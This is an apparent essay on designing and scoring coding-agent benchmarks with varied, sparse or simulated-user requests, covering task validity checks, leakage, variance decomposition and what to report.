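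Sparse requests are a greater concern for the tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Kim and colleagues sorted the requirements added to those issues into the same fields as the rest of the text, so a sparse request can omit a detail that someone added because the original issue didn't specify it. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those with unclear issues or unsuitable tests, but they judged the full issues.

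Agents can probably recover the missing information in some of RealSWE's sparse requests but not in others, and nobody has measured the proportions. Part of the drop in performance when requests omit the desired behaviour may come from tests that reject a reasonable reading of the request. Reviewers could estimate how much by reading the failed patches for tasks that agents solve only when they know the desired behaviour, and judging whether each patch does something the user could have meant.

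### A short opening and a user who knows the rest

King and Flanigan had a Llama 3.3 model turn each issue's title into a short opening request. The model then read the full issue and removed from the request any details that should emerge in conversation. For the export bug, the result might be "Can you help me fix the CSV export?" King and Flanigan reviewed all 500 openings by hand and changed 13%, mostly to turn an open-ended question into a request to resolve the issue.

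The same model plays the user, without ever seeing the fix or the tests. It may answer only from the issue, must say when it doesn't know something, and doesn't volunteer facts. Before sending each reply, the model checks it against a list of violations, such as inventing an answer or claiming to have run code. People who read 120 of the conversations found 97.5% free of faults, compared with 82.5% without this check.

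This design lets the agent recover more facts than RealSWE's does, but only those in the issue. If the issue never said what to do with unshipped orders, the user would have to reply "I'm not sure", and the agent would again have to guess.

### A fixed pool of facts

In UserSWE, Wu and colleagues give each task a pool of facts and beliefs that the user may reveal. A pool for the export bug, adapted from their format, might look like this:

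| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Clear symptom | The CSV export crashes when an order hasn't shipped. |
| Vague symptom | The order export isn't working. |
| Correct idea of the cause | Maybe it can't handle a missing shipping date. |
| Wrong idea of the cause | Maybe the file is too big. |
| Wanted result | Unshipped orders stay in the file with a blank date. |

The software that writes the pool can read the maintainers' fix. This helps it state the cause correctly but could also leak the solution, so Wu and colleagues block every name the fix introduces. If the fix added a function called `format_optional_date`, that name could not appear in the pool.

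The simulator picks the user's manner for each turn at random, using probabilities from the coding sessions described earlier. Each type of opening has its own set of probabilities, so a user who begins vaguely tends to continue differently from one who begins with a clear symptom. After the opening, the simulator first answers any direct question. If there isn't one, it raises the most serious failure that a user could see, then any gap in the main behaviour, then rarer cases.

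A conversation about the export bug might start with the user saying, "The order export isn't working, can you fix it?" The agent runs the export, finds the crash and changes the code to skip unshipped orders. The unshipped-order test fails because the file has two rows. The user's manner for the next turn is clear but mistaken, so the user says an unshipped order is missing from the file and suggests that the file is too big. The agent sees that its change removed the order and asks whether to include the order with a blank date. The user says yes, the agent makes the change, and both tests pass.

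The agent's first patch was a reasonable response to what it had heard. In a test without a user it would simply have failed.

A real UserSWE session went much the same way. The user said that a date object couldn't be saved as JSON, a common data format, and that an option to return text would help. The agent added an option called `as_string`. The user then wanted to choose the format, and the agent added that too, but the tests still failed. The user didn't mention until the third turn that calls using an argument named `pattern` were being rejected. Wu and colleagues point out that the project already used this name, so a careful agent might have found it sooner.

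Some users who are mistaken about the cause of a problem drop their theory when the agent gives a good reason, while others keep it until the agent shows them a test result or other hard evidence. Both kinds leave the task unchanged because they are wrong only about the cause. But a user who wrongly said that the shop didn't want unshipped orders in the file would change the goal.

### Requirements that arrive as the agent works

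*SWE-INTERACT* takes 25 tasks from each of three coding benchmarks and keeps their original graders. The simulated user has all the requirements, including the names the tests depend on. It opens with a vague request, then adds the requirements one at a time. It can search the agent's files and inspect the agent's changes, so it can respond to what the agent has written, but it can't edit the code or run the tests.

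The main risk is that the user never mentions something the grader requires. The researchers had a model label the causes of failed runs, and about 12% of the labels were for a requirement the user had never revealed. They call these likely false negatives. A run could have several labels but this one only once, so at least that share of the labelled runs had the problem. The best agents failed about 75% of the time. If their failures were typical, at least 9 in every 100 runs had a missing requirement, though some of those would have failed anyway.

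Another approach is to start from real conversations. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded coding sessions into tasks. They kept the user's first request and worked out what had prompted each later message. The simulator sends a correction such as "you dropped the unshipped orders" only if the new agent has made that mistake. By default, it stays silent after each of the agent's turns.

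Wu, Zhao and colleagues check whether the simulator remains faithful to the original user with a measure called Intent Coverage:

Intent Coverage = 0.70 × recall + 0.30 × precision

Recall measures how much of what the original user asked for appears in the simulator's messages, and precision measures how much of what those messages ask for was in the original requests. The score was between 0.68 and 0.72 for all seven agents, so the simulator was about equally faithful with each. Recall was only 0.71 to 0.74, which may not be a fault, because the simulator doesn't need to request something the agent has already done. But if it omitted a request that the agent hadn't met, the agent would lose points for something it was never told.

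SWE-Together's opening requests are real, which is a clear advantage over rewritten issues. But it has no complete version of each request for comparison, so it can't show how much the missing facts hurt agents' performance.

FeatureLoop changes how agents receive the requirements but keeps the starting code, final requirements and final tests the same. Agents receive the requirements all at the start, in stages, or in stages with reports of what still fails. Across 12 models, average success was 40.3% with everything at the start, 51.6% in stages and 64.1% in stages with failure reports.

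In SWE-INTERACT, by contrast, every agent did worse when the requirements came gradually. One likely reason for the difference is that FeatureLoop gives an agent with the full list only one coding session, while an agent with gradual requests gets another session each time the user returns. These extra sessions may account for part of the higher score. A fairer comparison would give the agent with the full list the same number of sessions, perhaps with a neutral message asking it to check its work. Researchers should therefore also hold the limits on turns and steps constant, unless they are studying the effect of those limits.

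### A variant that changes the task

Suppose that a language model rewrites the export issue in a casual style and produces this:

"Fix the CSV export, it blows up if an order hasn't shipped. We don't need those orders in there anyway."

This request sounds like one a real user would write, but its second sentence contradicts the issue, which requires unshipped orders to stay in the file. An agent that follows the request will produce two rows and fail the unshipped-order test, while one that ignores the user and keeps the order with a blank date will pass. The grader therefore rewards the wrong behaviour, and the lower score would look like evidence that casual wording confuses agents.

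A variant can also make the task too easy. "Use `format_optional_date` so unshipped orders get a blank date" states the right goal but reveals part of the fix, so a higher score on this version wouldn't show that agents handle users' wording well.

### Checks on a variant

The easiest check is to rerun the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests on the starting code and the reference solution, as Wu and colleagues do for each UserSWE task. FeatureLoop ran similar checks at every stage and, for some tasks, also tried alternative solutions that should pass and deliberately faulty ones that should fail.

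These checks are necessary because they show that the grader works and that a solution exists. But they never use the request, so they can't show whether it leads to that solution. The bad variant above would pass them all, because its starting code and reference solution are unchanged.

The reference solution can also fail for reasons unrelated to the code. SWE-Together has a language model check a fixed list of goals instead of running hidden tests. Of the 93 usable reference patches, only 73 (78%) passed. About a third of the unmet goals were about the process, such as explaining the change to the user, which no patch can do. A grader like this needs to be fixed before anyone can attribute an agent's failure to the request.

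Checking solvability means comparing what the agent can find out with what the tests require. A language model did this for all 72 UserSWE tasks, and a human curator read its findings and decided which tasks to revise or keep. The review could draw on the fix and the tests, which creates a risk of hindsight bias because a hint looks clearer to someone who already knows the answer. In a stricter check, a second person would predict the expected result from the agent's material alone, before seeing the tests. For the sparse export request, a reviewer who predicted "either a blank date or no row" would have found the problem.

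Sometimes it is better to change what the grader accepts. UserSWE allows a rewritten test if the agent's patch passes it, the starting code still fails it, and a reviewing model classifies it as checking the same behaviour. In one case, the agent's function for estimating a battery's charge was correct but had a different name from the maintainers' function, and the rewritten test accepted it. UserSWE granted about half of the requests for rewritten tests. Rewriting tests solves the problem of names the agent can't guess, but the two-row export would still fail because it behaves differently from the reference.

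A leak check searches the request, the pool and the user's replies for names or details that come only from the fix or the tests. The replies also need checking during the run. UserSWE's simulator receives the test results, and in one session it was about to send the agent details from the grader. A second model rewrote the message to say only that a saved name still contained "Mr", which a user could have noticed. The project may also contain the answer, so FeatureLoop ran its tests on later public versions of each project and dropped tasks whose complete solution was already there.

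Finally, the simulated user's answers must agree with the task. In one Dialogue-SWEBench task, a scikit-learn component that combines several models crashes if it is given weights and one of the models is missing. GPT-5-mini asked what should happen, and the simulated user replied that the component should raise an error. GPT-5 asked a similar question in a longer list, got no answer to it, and wrote a patch that skipped the missing model. King and Flanigan count GPT-5-mini's patch as correct and GPT-5's as wrong.

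But the opening request is a complaint that the component fails, so it is odd for the user to ask for an error. The simulated user may have confused the current behavior with the intended behavior. A reviewer can settle this by comparing the answer with the maintainers' fix and the tests.

If an answer contradicts the task, the designers should correct the user's instructions and rerun the task for every agent, including those that passed. A bad answer can also help an agent pass, so discarding only the failed runs would inflate the success rate.

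## How many variants to run and how to report the score

Each valid variant takes work to write and requires more runs. The number of variants a benchmark needs depends on what makes its scores vary.

### Three sources of variation

Some tasks are harder than others. Within a task, some messages give the agent a better chance than others. And with the same message, the agent may pass one run and fail the next. For T tasks, J messages per task and K runs per message, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

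variance = A/T + B/(TJ) + C/(TJK)

A is the variance between tasks, B the variance between messages for the same task, and C the variance between runs on one message. (These are not the success rates B and C used earlier to break down the gap.)

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and allows five runs of each, with B = 0.02 and C = 0.15. At this value of B, the success rate on a typical task varies between messages with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

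| Five runs per task | B/(TJ) | C/(TJK) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message, run five times | 0.00020 | 0.00030 | 0.00050 |
| Five messages, run once each | 0.00004 | 0.00030 | 0.00034 |

The second design uses the same number of runs and has less error, because every run also samples a new message. The gain is modest once A is included. For pass/fail results, the three variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. If p is 60%, A is 0.24 − 0.17 = 0.07, and the margin of error falls only from 6.8 points to 6.3. A stronger reason to use several messages is that the average then applies to users' messages in general, not just to the one the designers wrote, which may be easier than most.

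### What the formula assumes

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. The A/T term drops out for benchmark accuracy because it treats the tasks as a sample from a larger set. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

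The messages have to represent the kinds that users send, in the same proportions. If designers write one full and one sparse request per task, they should weight the two results by how common each kind is. Paraphrases written by a language model may not be representative, in which case adding more of them would make the estimated average more precise without correcting its bias. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the wording of multiple-choice questions in several ways. For Claude Opus 4.5, the largest drop averaged 6.5 points with typos and similar changes to words, but 0.4 points with paraphrases by GPT-4o. They suggest that a model's paraphrases may be easier for other models to read.

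The formula also assumes that designers draw the messages separately for each task. If they apply the same five styles to every task, a style that is hard for the agent lowers its score on all of them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes a term for this error, which can be written D/J, where D is the variance between styles and J is the number of styles. If the five styles differ by a standard deviation of 3 points, D/J is 0.00018. Ten times as many tasks would cut the 0.00034 in the table to 0.000034 but leave the 0.00018 unchanged. Using a single simulated user in every task creates a similar error.

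Finally, every variant must preserve the task, because one faulty variant can make an agent look highly sensitive to wording. Messing tested four versions of the instructions for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and they accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off as a result. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the instructions' share of the variance to 70%.

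### What repeated runs measure

Running the same message more times shows how consistently an agent handles it, which matters to users, but not how the agent would handle other messages. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks. In one, a customer asks for a quiet hotel room and gives the booking reference only when the agent asks for it. The grader checks that the request appears in the booking and that the agent has closed the support ticket. Each model attempted every task 20 times, with the same opening request each time.

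| Model | Average over all runs | Passed at least once in 20 | Passed all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91% | 70.02% | 13.81% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.66% | 84.22% | 3.16% |

GPT-5.4 passed all 20 runs on 128 tasks and failed all 20 on 45. On the other 334 tasks, a single run could have passed or failed. Opus and Kimi have almost the same average, but Opus passed every run on about 70 tasks and Kimi on 16. Someone who can check the result and try again might prefer Kimi, while someone who has to rely on the first attempt would want to know which tasks Opus does dependably.

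Passing 20 out of 20 does not prove that an agent is dependable, because an agent with an 86% chance of passing each time would get the same score about 5% of the time.

On coding tasks, scores vary between runs by more than many reported improvements. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose, with standard deviations above 1.5 points. (With 500 tasks, the invented C of 0.15 would give a standard deviation of 1.7 points.) *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per task and a 1-point gain about 36.

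### Choosing the numbers

An evaluator who wants to know whether the original message is too easy needs the difference between two scores for the same agent on the same tasks. The general difficulty of each task cancels out. If the agent gets K runs on the original message and one run on each of J other messages, the variance of the difference is roughly

(B + B/J + C/K + C/J) / T

This assumes that the original's advantage varies between tasks about as much as any other message's would. With 100 tasks and K = J = 5, the margin of error is 5.7 points, so the test could easily miss a 5-point gap. With 400 tasks it is 2.8 points. Using the same 4,000 runs on 100 tasks, with 20 runs of the original and 20 other messages per task, gives 3.7 points. When more tasks are available, it is therefore better to add tasks than to run each one more times.

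Running fewer tasks to test more messages is riskier on some benchmarks than on others. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results with fewer tasks. A quarter of the tasks was enough to settle most comparisons between agents on τ-bench, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%.

If the number of tasks is fixed, the best number of runs per message depends on costs. Let w be the cost of writing and checking a message and r the cost of a run. For a given budget, the error is smallest when

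K = √( (w/r) × (C/B) )

In the example, C/B is 7.5. If a message costs as much as ten runs and only one agent will use it, K is about 9. If 20 agents share the messages, each message costs half a run per agent and K falls to 2. If messages cost almost nothing, it is best to run each one once.

A pilot can provide estimates of B and C. Two runs of the same message disagree (one passes and the other fails) in a share 2C of pairs. Two runs of different messages for the same task disagree in a share 2(B + C). In the example these shares are 30% and 34%, and B is half the difference between them. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows a cheap way to collect repeated runs, which is to run all 880 tasks once and then rerun a random 220 of them. B is still hard to measure, because even with 500 pairs of each kind, the margin of error on the 4-point difference is about 6 points.

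B and C can't be separated without repeated runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question once and attributed up to half of a model's variance in performance to changes in the prompt. They acknowledge that this is an upper bound, and it could be well above the true share. The same method applied to the invented benchmark would attribute 71% of the variance to the messages (0.17 of 0.24), when the true share is 8%.

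### Keeping agents comparable

Designers can vary the messages and still give every agent the same test. They can draw the variants once, say five per task, then save them and reuse them for every agent, which is as repeatable as using a single message. With a simulated user, they can fix the opening, the private facts and the version of the simulator, though the later replies will still depend on what the agent does.

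Evaluators should then compare the agents task by task, subtracting one agent's average score from the other's and calculating the margin of error from these differences. Subtracting removes much of the effect of hard tasks and awkward messages, because they lower both agents' scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

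| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one run | 11 points |
| Problem by problem, one run | 8 points |
| Problem by problem, averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

The ranking of agents may change when the opening message changes. Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Some of those changes must be due to chance, because the researchers ran each version once and closely matched models swap places easily. To check a ranking, an evaluator can redraw the tasks at random many times, keeping each task's messages and runs together, and count how often the same agent comes out ahead.

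### Private sets and renewal

Once the saved variants are public, models can memorise them and developers can tune to them, just as they can with a single fixed message. But a trick that depends on one exact phrase will fail on the other messages.

Reporting only the best of several scores can inflate the result, even without deliberate tuning. Messing cites Llama 4, whose developer tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and published only the best score. If 27 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be two standard errors too high. That is about 4.5 points with the single message in the first table and 3.7 points with five messages.

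One remedy is to write two sets of variants by the same procedure and publish only one. An agent that scores much higher on the public set than on the private one, when other agents don't, has probably benefited from exposure to the public wording. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme keeps its test data private for a similar reason, although its first three tasks involve image analysis, not agents.

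Outsiders can't check whether private messages preserve the task, so the designers should let an independent reviewer see them. Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers also sends the messages to the developer. Private messages, like any rewording, don't stop a model from using a patch it has memorised.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend replacing fixed sets of tests with generators whose settings evaluators can change. Designers could generate a new set each year, use it for every agent that year, and publish it when they retire it. To compare scores from different years, they could run several agents on both sets and measure how much harder the new one is. Those agents would need to predate the publication of both sets, because otherwise a lower score on the new set could also mean that they had learned the old one.

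### Mean, worst case or spread

Suppose that three agents have these invented success rates on four kinds of request, each measured with so many runs that chance hardly matters.

| Agent | Full | Reworded | Sparse | Vague | Mean | Worst | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Y | 72% | 70% | 68% | 34% | 61% | 34% | 38 |
| Z | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |

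The mean predicts how often users will succeed, so it suits a public comparison or a decision about which agent to offer to many people. It should weight each kind of request by how often users make it. If only 5% of requests are vague and the other three kinds are equally common, Y's mean rises to 68%, well ahead of X's.

The worst-case score suits a company that plans to let an agent act unattended, because a 34% success rate for one group of customers would be a serious problem. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

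But the lowest of several noisy scores is too low on average. If an agent has a 60% chance of passing with every message, and the evaluator runs five messages once each and counts a task as solved only if all five pass, the agent will score about 8% (0.6⁵), even though wording has no effect. Averaging each of five styles over 100 tasks and reporting the lowest average reduces the bias, but with the invented variances the result would still be nearly 5 points too low. Rerunning the worst-scoring style and using only the new score would remove this bias. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also reports the mean of the worst fifth of runs, which depends less on a single unlucky result.

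A reported "worst case" is also only the worst of the messages that somebody tried, because nobody knows the worst possible message in advance. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found a 45-point gap between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat, an early open model, and no reliable way to predict which wording would be worst.

Spread helps developers find where wording matters, but it is a poor main score. X and Z both have a spread of zero, and so would an agent that failed every task. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) avoids rewarding consistent failure by measuring spread only on questions that the model answers correctly with at least one wording, but two agents' spreads may then be based on different questions. For most purposes, the best single figure is the mean score, weighted by how often users send each kind of request, with the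 score on the worst kind reported beside it.

### What to put in the report

NIST invited comments until March 2026 on draft guidance for running and reporting benchmarks, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks that reports include the variation between runs on each task, the effect of changed inputs, and worst-case outcomes. For a benchmark with varied messages, a reader would need to know:

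- **The users.** Whose messages the variants represent, when and where the designers collected the evidence, and what weight each kind of message has. Session collections differ too much for "real users" to be an adequate description.
- **The variants.** Who or what wrote them, how the designers checked that they preserve the task, how many they rejected, and some examples.
- **The simulated user.** The model and version, its full instructions, and how often it broke them.
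- **Both scores.** Success on the original and varied messages, for the same tasks and limits on turns, with the difference between them.
- **The uncertainty.** The numbers of tasks, messages and runs, and whether the margin of error covers all three. Messing warns that an interval based only on reruns is a lower bound on the uncertainty.
- **The ranking.** Whether the order of the agents is the same on both sets of messages, and which pairs are too close to call.
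- **The environment.** The operating system and the versions of the model, harness and tools.

The last item can affect results more than expected. In Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026), several models given the same prompt chose .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. If the original messages ran on one machine and the variants on another, part of the difference in scores might come from the change of machine.

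The report should also include a small check with human users. NIST's ARIA programme already combines automated model tests with field tests involving human users, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. For an agent benchmark, evaluators could pick 50 tasks at random and have four people attempt each one. They shouldn't pick tasks by how often the agent passed with the simulator, because regression to the mean would distort the comparison.

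At a success rate near 60%, these 200 conversations give a margin of error of about 7 points, or more if people's results on the same task tend to agree. That is precise enough to detect a 14-point overstatement, the largest in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but not a 5-point one. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 conversations.

Collecting only people's opening messages is even cheaper. The evaluators could show each person the broken spreadsheet or the wrong order, without a written request they could copy, and ask what they would type to the agent. They could then count how often people mention the result they want and compare that with how often the variants do. They could also reuse the messages to test any number of agents without recruiting anybody again.
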